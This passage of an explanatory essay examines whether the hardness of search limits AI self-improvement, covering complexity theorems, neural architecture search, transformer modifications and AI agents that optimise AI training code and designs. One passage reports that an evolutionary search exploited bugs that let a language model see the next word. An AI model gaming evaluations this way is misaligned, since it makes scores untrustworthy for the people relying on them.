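3. If the formula has no solution, a network with no hidden units is a good enough imitation. If it has one, any imitation needs at least three.

A fast method for finding the smallest number would therefore solve satisfiability. But the tolerance shrinks exponentially with the number of variables, and for 100 variables it is about 5 × 10<sup>−32</sup>, far finer than any engineer needs. With one input, the proof also doesn't rule out a fast method whose answer is sometimes three units too high.

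Removing useless parts from a network doesn't always lead to the smallest equivalent network either. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of the function that returns its input unchanged. Two ReLUs can compute it as max(0, x) − max(0, −x), and deleting either one changes the function. But a direct connection from input to output computes the same function with no hidden units.

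Engineers need to find a network that beats the current one on real data. None of these theorems covers that task, and theorists have not proved it NP-hard.

### Searching without hints

Suppose that exactly one of M designs is good, and nothing about a design, or about the results of other tests, indicates which one it is. The good design is equally likely to be at any position in the order a searcher chooses, so finding it takes (M + 1)/2 tests on average. For the 510 million designs above, that is about 255 million training runs. A more intelligent searcher can't do better, because each failed test rules out only one design.

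If K designs are good, the average number of tests falls to (M + 1)/(K + 1), which is about 100 million when 10<sup>20</sup> of 10<sup>28</sup> designs are good. The average depends on the size of the space only relative to the number of good designs.

Hints can make a search much shorter. Guessing a number between 1 and a million takes about 500,000 tries on average if you are told only whether each guess is right, but at most 20 if you are also told whether the number is higher or lower.

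David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 No Free Lunch theorems extend the no-hints argument to every search method. They show that any two methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well after any given number of tests, when performance is averaged with equal weight over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates.

For example, suppose designs A, B and C can each score 0 or 1, which gives eight possible score tables. One searcher always tests A and then B. Another tests A, then tests B if A scored 1 or C if A scored 0. Each finds a 1 within two tests in six of the eight tables. The second searcher gains nothing by reacting to the first result, because B and C each score 1 in half of the tables where A scores 0.

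De Wynter uses the theorem to argue, correctly, that no single fixed network can be the best choice across all possible tasks. But the theorem depends on giving equal weight to every score table, and almost all of those tables are pure noise. If real designs were like that, adding one unit to an excellent network would give it a random score, and moving towards worse designs would work as well as moving towards better ones. In practice, similar networks usually get similar scores.

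### Three hundred random tries

Even without hints, a searcher can find a fairly good design quickly by choosing at random. Each choice has a 99% chance of missing the top 1% of designs, so the chance that n independent choices all miss it is 0.99<sup>n</sup>. This falls below 5% at n = 299. The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the space, so n is the same for a thousand designs and for 10<sup>28</sup>.

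How much this helps depends on how rare a good enough design is.

| Share of designs that are good enough | Random tries for a 95% chance of finding one | Time at one hour each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | About a day |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 12 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4 months |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 340 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Nearly all arbitrary programs do nothing useful, so even the top 1% of them would be mostly useless. Engineers can avoid this by searching only designs that are likely to work. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, note that prior knowledge about suitable architectures can shrink the search space and simplify the search. However, if every design in the space is decent, the top 1% may be only slightly better than the rest.

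Self-improvement needs a series of improvements, and random choice produces them more and more slowly. If no two designs have the same score, the chance that the next random design beats all n earlier ones is 1/(n + 1). On average, 300 random tries produce about 6 new best designs, counting the first, and 300 million produce about 20. To do better, a searcher has to use what it has learned, for example by making small changes to the best design so far.

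### Compilers and chip design

An older argument, common in online debates, is that improvements in hardware and software will soon stop if P differs from NP. Faster AI systems need better chips and better use of memory, and laying out circuits and managing memory involve versions of the travelling-salesman problem and graph colouring, which are NP-hard.

Graph colouring comes up in compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. A processor has a few very fast storage slots called registers, often 16 or 32, and the compiler has to assign values to them so that two values in use at the same time never share one. If we draw each value as a point, join any two points whose values are in use together, and treat each register as a colour, the task is to colour the points so that joined points always differ. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee even a rough approximation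 of the smallest number of colours for arbitrary graphs.

Compilers routinely do this anyway, often with a simple rule. With 16 registers, a value that conflicts with fewer than 16 others can always get a register after the others have theirs, so the compiler sets it aside and looks at the rest. If every remaining value has at least 16 conflicts, the compiler may move one to main memory, which adds a few slower instructions. With an imperfect solution, the program still works but runs a little slower.

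The networks that come from real programs can also be easier than the worst case. Many compilers first rewrite the code so that each variable gets its value in only one place. A fast method can then colour the resulting networks with the fewest possible colours. But when there are too few registers, choosing which values to leave in memory is still NP-hard.

Researchers have also found the exact solution to an 85,900-city travelling-salesman problem that came from a chip application at Bell Labs. For larger problems, a near-perfect route is usually good enough, and *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that the last fraction of a percentage point of improvement can take enormous amounts of computation.

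The tools that place components on a chip are harder to judge, because nobody knows the best layout of a real chip with billions of components. On artificial layouts with a known best answer, tools from the early 2000s did much worse than the route-finders, in some tests using about twice as much wire as necessary. But engineers have gone from a few thousand transistors per chip in the early 1970s to more than 100 billion today without optimal layouts, and any remaining gap leaves room for improvement.

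Engineers can also change the problem. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of warehouse robots, which may be worse than people at finding their way around but can follow lines painted on the floor. Chip designers similarly build circuits from standard blocks of equal height, arranged in rows, because tools can place these more easily than arbitrary shapes.

Finding the best possible code is undecidable. A perfect compiler would turn every program into the shortest one that behaves the same way. It would reduce any program that runs forever without output to a tiny loop, so checking for that loop would solve the halting problem. Every compiler therefore leaves some program longer than it needs to be, and a programmer could improve the compiler by adding that program as a special case. Compiler writers call this their full employment theorem, because there is always a better compiler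 to write.

Yampolskiy describes a case in which self-improvement does stall. An optimising compiler applied to its own code might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, and soon stop improving. It stops because it still applies the same set of optimisations, however fast it runs, and soon has nothing left to change, not because of NP-hardness. It could improve further only if a person or another program gave it new optimisations.

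## How searchable has the space of neural network designs proved to be?

The theorems don't establish how hard it is to find better networks in practice. That depends on four things researchers can measure: what share of designs are good, whether similar designs get similar scores, how much computation it takes to estimate a design's score, and whether results from small networks hold for large ones. Most of the measurements come from neural architecture search (NAS), the automated search over architectures, which was most active between about 2016 and 2021. Its early methods are outdated, but the measurements are still relevant to the search objection.

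### Training every candidate

The modern work began when Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network, the controller, to design others. The controller describes a design as a list of choices, such as the height, width and number of the filters in each layer. A filter is a small pattern that a layer checks for all over an image. A computer trains the design on 45,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection and measures its accuracy on 5,000 others. An update to the controller then makes the same choices more likely if the accuracy beats the recent average, and less likely if it falls short.

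Each of those three choices had four options, which gives 64 combinations per layer. A network of 15 layers therefore had 64<sup>15</sup>, or about 10<sup>27</sup>, possible designs, even without counting connections that skip layers. The controller tried 12,800 designs, and its best result was a 3.65% error on the test images. Zoph and Le's comparison includes a hand-designed network with a 3.46% error, so the search nearly matched the best human designs on this task but didn't beat them. It did beat the previous record on a small language task.

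The search ran on 800 GPUs. It took two weeks, according to a later survey, *Neural Architecture Search: Insights from 1000 Papers* (White and colleagues, 2023). That is about 11,200 GPU-days, or 21 GPU-hours per design.

Zoph and Vasudevan (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, made the problem smaller by searching only for a cell, a small module of a few operations, and building networks from stacked copies of it. They found the cell using small networks on CIFAR-10, then stacked more copies to classify the larger photographs of ImageNet. The resulting network, NASNet, was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the best human design and needed 28% less computation. *SNAS* (2018) reports that the search took 1,800 GPU-days.

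The controller turned out to be unnecessary. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, searched the same cells with a simple form of evolution. It starts with 100 trained networks of random design and repeats four steps:

1. Pick 25 networks at random and take the most accurate as the parent.
2. Copy the parent's design with one random change, such as a different operation or a rewired connection.
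3. Train the new network and add it to the population.
4. Remove the oldest network, however accurate it is.

The last step prevents a network that scored well by chance from staying in the population and producing more children. Every network eventually leaves, so a design survives only if its copies also do well after training from scratch.

Evolution of this kind depends on similar designs performing similarly. Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, training 20,000 networks per run with the same code. Evolution improved fastest at the start, reinforcement learning caught up, and both beat random search. Good designs in this space must therefore have been similar to other good designs. An enlarged version of the best evolved design, AmoebaNet-A, set a record of 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet.

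### Scoring without training

Each of these runs took 450 GPUs about a week. Nearly all of that computing time went into training thousands of networks, most of which the researchers then threw away.

*Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018), known as ENAS, treats every candidate as part of one large network. Each possible operation has one set of weights, shared by all candidates that contain it. The search scores a candidate by running some validation images through its part of the network, which takes seconds instead of hours. The whole search took less than a day on one GPU.

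*DARTS* (2018) also trains a single large network, but it replaces the controller with gradient descent. A choice between operations normally has no slope to follow, so DARTS computes all of them and mixes the results. Each operation o has an adjustable number α<sub>o</sub>, and its share of the mixture is

e<sup>α<sub>o</sub></sup> / (the sum of e<sup>α</sup> over all the operations).

If three operations have α values of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are about 67%, 24% and 9%. A small increase in the first value changes the network's output slightly, so the error has a slope with respect to the design. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the error on the training data and the α values to lower the error on the validation data. When the search ends, the searcher keeps only the operation with the largest share.

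The table shows how much the GPU time needed for a search fell. The error rates, compiled in *BNAS* (2020), are for networks small enough to run on a phone. The same paper gives an error rate of 29.4% for MobileNet, a hand-designed network of similar size. The searches used different types of GPU, so their times are only roughly comparable.

| Search | Networks trained during the search | GPU-days | Error on ImageNet |
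|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 12,800 | about 11,200 | not tested |
| NASNet | 20,000 | 1,800 | 26.0% |
| Regularised evolution | 20,000 | about 3,150 | 25.5% |
| ENAS | one shared network | under 1 | not tested |
| DARTS | one shared network | about 4 | 26.7% |

Evolution used almost 800 times as much compute as DARTS, and DARTS's error was 1.2 points higher. But shared weights give only a rough estimate of how well a design would do with its own weights, and a design that needs unusual weights will look worse than it is. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* points out that searching with shared weights is not guaranteed to converge and that sharing prevents any single design from reaching its best performance.

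### How well random designs do

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) tested whether the search method mattered in low-compute searches by comparing them with two versions of random search. The first trains many random designs briefly, drops the weak ones and continues training the rest. It did at least as well as ENAS on both standard benchmarks, one for images and one for language. The second picks designs at random but scores them with shared weights, and it set a record on the language benchmark. So ENAS owed much of its success to its search space and shared-weight scoring, and little to its controller.

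In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019), Antoine Yang and colleagues compared eight search methods on five image datasets. They measured each method against the average of randomly chosen designs from the same space, trained in the same way. Many of the methods struggled to beat this average by a significant margin. In the DARTS search space, accuracies were so close that a different random seed could change which design ranked first. Tricks used in the final training affected the reported scores more than the choice of design did, and the fixed outer structure mattered more than the operations inside the cells.

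These results are consistent with the finding that evolution beats random search, but that advantage was within a space where almost everything worked. The NASNet space fixes the order of the cells, limits each cell to five pairs of operations, and offers eight operations, including several kinds of convolution and pooling that engineers already knew to be useful. People had therefore done most of the searching before the program started, and Zoph and Vasudevan called the design of the space their key contribution.

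This is evidence both for and against the search objection. Good designs can be very common even in a space of 10<sup>28</sup> designs. But they were common here because experts had left out the bad ones, and the best designs were only slightly better than the average.

### A complete table of designs

In 2019, Chris Ying and colleagues published NAS-Bench-101, the results of training every design in one small space. *FreeREA* (2022) describes each design as a cell with at most seven nodes, at most nine connections and three types of operation. Seven nodes and three operations gave about 510 million designs in the earlier count, but limiting the connections and removing duplicates and broken designs left only 423,624. Ying and colleagues trained each one three times at each of four training lengths, from 4 to 108 passes over the data. That made over 5 million trained networks, according to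 *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025). *A Comprehensive Survey on Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2021) puts the computation at 120 years on one of Google's TPU chips.

With the full table, anyone can measure how common good designs are. More than half of the networks classified over 90% of the test images correctly. The best reached 94.32%, compared with 93.12% for a cell modelled on ResNet, a well-known human design from 2015. Exhaustive search therefore improved on the ResNet-like cell by 1.2 percentage points, removing about a sixth of its errors.

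Ying and colleagues also used the table to measure how closely the accuracies of similar designs match. They took random walks through the space, changing one operation or connection at a time. Designs a few changes apart had clearly correlated accuracies, but at about six changes the correlation was indistinguishable from noise. A searcher who finds a good cell therefore learns something about similar cells, but little about cells that differ from it in most respects.

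The table covers only one small space of image classifiers, and experts chose its operations too. It can't show whether whole programs or entirely new kinds of network are as easy to search.

### Searching from basic operations

AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and three colleagues at Google published in 2020, removed most of the expert knowledge. It searched over complete learning algorithms, written as short programs of basic mathematical instructions such as adding two numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector. Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from mistakes. The search started from empty programs, with no layers or gradient descent built in.

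Good programs were extremely rare, as few as one in 10<sup>12</sup> on some simple tasks. Random search would need about 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> tries for a 95% chance of finding one, by the same calculation that gives 299 tries for the top 1% of designs. At 10,000 tries per second, that would take a single processor almost ten years for one simple task. Evolution did much better than random search, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder. It rediscovered two-layer networks trained by gradient descent, and later some modern techniques, such as averaging the weights during training. These results were impressive for a search without built-in knowledge, but it took a huge amount of computing to find ideas that people already had.

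Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* that NAS failed to discover self-attention, the central operation of the transformer, before people did because its search spaces were restricted. A search through stacked convolution cells, for example, can find better convolution cells but nothing outside that space. They therefore used evolutionary search to assemble language models from basic operations such as matrix multiplication, and trained 1,000 candidates in each run.

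The results are given in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. On a small collection of Shakespeare's plays, the designs found from scratch averaged 6.11, against 6.14 for a standard transformer. On a harder collection of children's stories, they averaged 18.36, against 9.00 for the transformer. Starting the search from the standard transformer gave 5.66 on Shakespeare but no improvement on the stories.

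Results also varied widely between runs. On a set of six artificial tasks, three runs of the same search produced designs with average accuracies of 84%, 66% and 65%, compared with 88% for a transformer. All the designs used some form of attention to mix information between words, but this is weak evidence that attention is hard to improve on, because the only alternative in the search space was convolution.

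During development, the search also exploited bugs in the researchers' code. A language model must not have access to the next word while it learns to predict it, but in early versions of the code, a few unusual combinations of operations gave it that access. Woehrle and colleagues discovered these bugs because the evolutionary search kept finding those combinations.

### Retesting changes to the transformer

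Most improvements to language models have come from people proposing changes to the transformer and reporting that they helped. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) retested more than 40 such changes with the same code and training settings. Only about five gave a meaningful improvement, and extra tuning rarely made any of the others work.

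Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, repeated the test with 19 newer changes to the Transformer. They trained models with 1.2 billion weights, each on about 23 billion word fragments, and averaged each model's scores over 12 benchmarks. Retraining the unchanged model with different random seeds moved this average by about 0.2 points, so they treated a difference of more than 0.4 points as a sign of a real effect.

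Six of the 19 changes passed this threshold as improvements, six made the model worse, and seven made no clear difference. But with 19 tests, at least one false positive is more likely than not. Only two improvements remained after correction for this. The larger, Softpick, added 0.9 points by setting below-average attention weights to zero.

Zhao and colleagues then trained some of the models again with 3 billion weights. HybridNorm, the second of the two improvements, now broke down during training with all three random seeds. The seven promising changes that finished training all beat the unchanged model, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, and the two that had done badly still did badly. But among the good ones, Softpick fell from first to sixth, and a combination that had not stood out at the smaller size came first.

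Small models were therefore useful for rejecting bad ideas but poor for ranking good ones. The unchanged 3-billion-weight model was trained only once, so an unlucky run would make all seven changes look better than they are. But the gains were several times larger than the usual variation between seeds at the smaller size, so some are probably real. Most changes may appear not to transfer partly because their gains are too small for one run to confirm.

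The score that is easiest to measure, the model's error in predicting new text, was also misleading in some cases. Engineers often judge a change by this error because it requires no benchmarks. Replacing the usual attention formula with a sigmoid function raised the error by only 2.4% but lowered the benchmark average by 16 points. Such mismatches were especially common for changes to attention, while the two measures mostly agreed for changes elsewhere in the network.

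These tests also have limits. Zhao and colleagues used the same training settings for every change, and some inventors had reported gains only in much larger models. A developer who relied on the small tests would have rejected those changes, perhaps wrongly.

### What automated search contributed

Several discoveries made by search are still in use, all of them small parts of networks. In 2017, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le searched for activation functions, the simple curves that networks apply to each weighted sum. The best they found, Swish, multiplies the input by a sigmoid of itself. Other researchers had already designed nearly the same function by hand, but it had attracted little attention. In 2020, Noam Shazeer at Google combined Swish with a gate, a second weighted sum that scales the first. He said he couldn't explain why it worked. The combination, SwiGLU, is now standard in language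 models.

Primer (2021) came from a search over the low-level operations that make up a transformer program. David So and colleagues at Google found that most of its gains came from squaring the output of the ReLU and adding a small convolution inside the attention step. They reported that Primer cut the compute needed to train one 500-million-weight model by a factor of four. NVIDIA later used the squared ReLU in its Nemotron-4 model. In Zhao and colleagues' retest, the squared ReLU added 0.5 points at the smaller size and 0.9 at the larger, an encouraging result that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Their baseline already used SwiGLU, which explains part of the difference from the original claim.

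Lion (2023) is a training rule rather than a piece of architecture. Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google found it by evolving the code of AdamW, the usual rule for adjusting weights, and testing promising versions on larger and larger tasks. At each step, Lion moves every weight by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of a running average of past slopes. It stores one extra number per weight instead of AdamW's two. It did clearly better than AdamW on several image tasks and about as well on language. MosaicML trained its MPT-7B language model with Lion that year, but Lion didn't displace AdamW, which Zhao and colleagues used for all their models.

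The searches that produced these parts all changed a working system, used a small and flexible set of operations, and produced a result that engineers could move into other models. None of them produced a new kind of network.

### What is left of the 2017 transformer

*Context Collapse* (2026) describes the original transformer as an encoder that reads the input text and a decoder that writes the output, both made of repeated layers. An attention step compares each word fragment, or token, with the others and gives it information from the relevant ones. A feed-forward step then processes each token separately. Engineers have since changed nearly every part of this design.

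| Part in 2017 | Common replacement | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | Decoder only | Human design |
| Position of each token added to the input | Rotary positions, which rotate the numbers that attention compares | Human design |
| Normalisation (rescaling of the numbers) after each step | Normalisation before each step | Human design, later supported by theory |
| ReLU in the feed-forward step | SwiGLU | Human design using a function found by search |
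| The same feed-forward weights for every token | Mixture of experts, which uses only some of the weights for each token | Human design |
| Full attention in every layer | Shared, compressed or sparse attention, often mixed with recurrent layers | Mostly human design, with a few layouts found by search |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the third change to stability. When a network normalises after each step of its computation, training can fail unless engineers raise the learning rate very gradually at the start. HybridNorm, the change that broke down at 3 billion weights, had moved one of the two normalisations back towards its 2017 position. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) lists rotary positions and mixtures of experts among the main developments in open models, but still calls the transformer the dominant design.

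Attention is changing fastest, because it takes a lot of computation and memory on long texts. If the model compares every token with all the earlier ones, a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons, and the model has to store a record of every token. Some designs share these records between several parts of the attention step, or compress them. Others compare each token with only a selection of earlier ones. Still others use recurrent layers, which keep a fixed-size summary and update it with each token. These layers need little computation and memory, but they can't look up an individual word that the summary has lost.

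*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 58 model releases by the type of attention they use. None of the six releases from 2022 and 2023 mixed types, compared with 9 of 25 from 2024 and 2025 and 17 of 27 from 2026, up to late September. The researchers chose the releases themselves, so the proportions are only a rough guide to the whole field.

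Nine of 11 top open-weight models examined in September 2026 combine different types of layer. Anyone can download the trained weights of these models. Kimi K3 and the three Qwen3.8 models use three recurrent layers for every attention layer, while K2-Horizon still uses full attention throughout. All 11 keep some layers that can look up individual earlier tokens, as the 2017 transformer did.

People set most of these layouts by hand, usually as a fixed repeating pattern, but search has also been used. Jet-Nemotron starts from a trained transformer and searches for which layers should keep full attention and which less compute-intensive replacement works best in the others. Another method replaces attention in every layer, then restores it in one layer at a time and measures how much closer the model gets to the original. Because both methods start from a model that already works, scoring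 a candidate takes much less compute than it would if each one were trained from scratch.

The transformer's persistence has at least two possible explanations. Radically different designs that work better may be rare or may not exist. Or they may exist but be hard to recognise, because a new design has to compete with years of tuning and with chips and software built around the transformer's operations. Small tests could miss its advantages, and full-scale tests are expensive. We can't tell from the transformer's persistence alone which explanation is right.

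The record of the individual parts is easier to interpret. Each replacement in the table worked without the others, so engineers could adopt them one at a time and keep a working model throughout. They sometimes reversed a change. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, combined full attention with a kind that takes less compute in an early model, returned to full attention in the next, and then adopted a mixture of full and sparse attention.

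## What do AI agents find when they search for better AI systems?

In the architecture searches of the late 2010s, researchers defined the possible changes and a program chose among them. Since 2025, researchers have had language models write the changes as code, while an ordinary program tests each one. These agents have found real improvements, most of them small. They have done much worse on research questions for which nobody can write such a test.

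### A language model as the source of ideas

The Darwin Gödel Machine runs a loop of this kind on an agent's own code. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve runs it on almost any program that a computer can score. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works. An engineer supplies a complete program, marks the parts that may change and writes a scoring function. The system then repeats five steps:

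1. It picks a program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others for inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt, with their scores and any background material from the engineer.
3. A language model writes a change to the chosen program.
4. The scoring function runs the new program, starting with short tests so that bad candidates drop out early.
5. The new program and its scores go into the database.

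Regularised evolution, which Real and colleagues used on image classifiers, also made small changes to good designs, but it chose each change at random from a short list. Random edits to ordinary code would nearly always break it. A language model is trained on a great many papers and programs, so it mostly proposes changes an engineer might try. In one example from Novikov and colleagues, a model given the code for a small image classifier suggests a larger network and a switch to the AdamW training rule.

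A search needs fewer tests when the language model suggests better candidates. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system with smaller language models, needed millions of proposals, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. Each test can therefore use much more computing. FunSearch's tests could take at most 20 minutes on one processor, but AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing on each candidate.

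Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve does better when it uses a stronger language model. This suggests that intelligence helps even in a hard search. A stronger model still can't predict with certainty which change will work, but it wastes fewer tests. However, a model trained on published work may keep suggesting published ideas.

### Training code, chips and data centres

Google DeepMind's announcement post, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication in the code that trains Gemini, DeepMind's family of language models. The change made this piece of code 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it slightly sped up the training of the models it depends on.

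If making the code 23% faster saved 1% of the total training time, the code accounted for about 5% of that time, because a 23% gain in speed cuts running time by about 19%. Speeding up that code further could therefore never have saved more than about 5% in total. But 1% of a $100 million training run is $1 million, and DeepMind says the search took days where experts would have needed weeks. AlphaEvolve also sped up one implementation of FlashAttention, a widely used routine for the attention step, by up to 32.5%.

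Another change removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a future version of Google's TPU chips. Engineers accepted it only after verifying that the new circuit still worked correctly. This check is much stricter than a benchmark, and it is possible because a circuit has only finitely many inputs and satisfiability solvers routinely handle hardware verification.

AlphaEvolve also found a better rule of thumb for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. DeepMind says the new rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. AlphaEvolve didn't solve the underlying problem of packing jobs with different memory and processor needs onto as few machines as possible, which is NP-hard. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* describes the system as especially well suited to NP-hard problems.

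All of these figures come from Google, and outsiders can't repeat measurements on private code. The mathematical results are easier to check. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. Anyone can confirm this by expanding the formulas. AlphaEvolve found the formulas by improving a program that searches for them, in 15 successive changes. The faster Gemini code came from the way the multiplication was split up, not from this result.

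### Experiments on small models

In 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, built autoresearch, a much simpler version of the loop. Schmid describes its rules in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*. The agent may edit only the file that trains the model, not the data or the evaluation code. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, keeps each change only if the score improves, and reads the record of earlier experiments before planning the next one.

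Fortune (2026) reports that an agent Karpathy left running for two days carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. According to Schmid, one of them fixed a missing scaling factor in the attention step that Karpathy had overlooked.

The number of improvements means little by itself, because 700 experiments would produce about 21 false improvements if each useless change had a 3% chance of looking better by luck. Karpathy's test on a larger model is better evidence. With all 20 changes applied, its training time fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or a little over half a percent per change. The larger model was still small, and Schmid warns that this wasn't a controlled study. However, Karpathy had already tuned the code well, so the agent was not just fixing obvious mistakes.

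Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports far larger gains on a similar task in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and Claude has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

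This doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster. The company warns against that reading because the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. A 50-fold speedup is possible only if the starting code wastes at least 98% of its time. Autoresearch and AlphaEvolve started from code that engineers had already tuned, and their gains were only 11% and 1%. Anthropic's comparison between models is more informative because every model starts from the same code, and it shows that Claude became much better at this kind of work within a year. The comparison with people is weaker, since someone who kept going for several weeks might achieve far more than a fourfold gain.

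The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, allows a more direct comparison with people. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed error on eight GPUs as fast as possible. METR (2026) classified all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026, as the time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four of the records are credited to an AI agent and a person. One agent found that the code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

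METR rated all four ideas as shallow or moderate, and as borrowed or adapted from earlier work. But most of the human records were similar. Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster, while all the ideas together made it 31 times faster. METR concludes that four records are too few to tell whether agents have shallower ideas than people. The contest also doesn't record failed attempts, or how much the human partners contributed.

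### New designs for attention

A new architecture is harder to test than a faster version of the same calculation, because someone has to train a model with it.

In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models search for better forms of linear attention, a family of designs that need much less computation than full attention on long texts. Their system, ASI-Arch, started with notes on about 100 research papers. One agent proposed designs and wrote the code, another trained the models and fixed bugs, and a third compared each result with those of similar designs.

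ASI-Arch trained 1,773 designs with 20 million weights each, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet, the human-made design it started from. Xu and colleagues then tested about 150 of these at 340 million weights and counted 105 as state of the art. They then trained five at 1.3 billion weights. The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

The best of the five scored 0.97 percentage points higher than DeltaNet, averaged over 14 benchmarks. Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, scored 0.34 points higher. Xu and colleagues therefore claim nearly three times the gain of Mamba2. There are several reasons to discount this:

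- Mamba2's gain is small enough to be partly luck. When Zhao and colleagues retrained a model of similar size with different random seeds, their benchmark average moved by about 0.2 points. If Mamba2's true gain were 0.6 points, the ratio would be 1.6.
- The five designs gained 0.77 points on average on the benchmarks that had guided the search, but only 0.29 on six new ones. One of the five was just 0.07 points better than DeltaNet overall.
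- The new designs trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used between 1.4 and 2 times as much memory. In the time they took to train on 15 billion tokens, DeltaNet could have trained on 18 to 22 billion.

The best design is probably better than DeltaNet per token, since its gain is several times the usual variation between seeds, but it may not be better per hour of computing. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same gain and applies a similar loop to training data and training algorithms.

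*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (October 2026) uses a fairer comparison, in which designs that need more computation train on fewer tokens. Sixteen agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, share a budget of 80 trials and take turns proposing designs so that they don't repeat one another. After each agent has had one trial, a rule gives more trials to agents whose ideas have done well but occasionally returns to the others. The search uses models of about 150 million weights, and the best design is then scaled up to 1.3 billion. The baseline is GDN2, a more recent human design than DeltaNet.

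ASI-Arch mostly combined known parts. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the source of each design idea. In the 105 best designs, 48.6% of the ideas came from research papers, 44.8% came from the system's own earlier experiments and 6.6% were original. In the other designs, 10.4% were original, so originality did not lead to better results here. These figures depend on the language model's judgement, but the best designs also look like combinations of known parts, since they mainly add gates and convolutions that choose between several ways of processing each token.

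Prior knowledge helped a great deal. Xu and colleagues compared ASI-Arch, which used notes on research papers, with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose system. Both used the same language model and made 120 attempts. ASI-Arch produced a usable design in 37.4% of its attempts and OpenEvolve in 8.3%. The best ASI-Arch design lowered the training error by 6.4%, and the best OpenEvolve design lowered it by 0.9%. People had compiled the notes for ASI-Arch, but the system did about as well in a short run with notes compiled by GPT-5.5.

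### Questions without a score

In all of these searches, people chose the question and a program scored the answers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that no program could score.

Other researchers had already submitted AI-written papers to conferences, and in 2025 one passed the acceptance threshold at a workshop. But peer review is partly luck. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

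Kirgis and colleagues instead took questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ too much from the data that a model was built to handle. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, GPU time, internet access and $3,000 to spend on the language model. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers.

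They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. But they found some of the agents' minor results interesting, and thought the initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People intervened only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their co-authors beforehand, and nine of the 11 who answered on this point expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

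The agents failed because they gave up on good ideas too early and didn't return to them. On the data question, the agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly based on small tests with artificial data. It then argued that no such method could exist, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". On the persona question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one approach after five hours.

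The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human reviewers. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. Each time, the agents added caveats or narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both agents stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways on the same data question, although it spent its $3,000 in just over two days. It did find a dataset with real changes instead of artificial ones.

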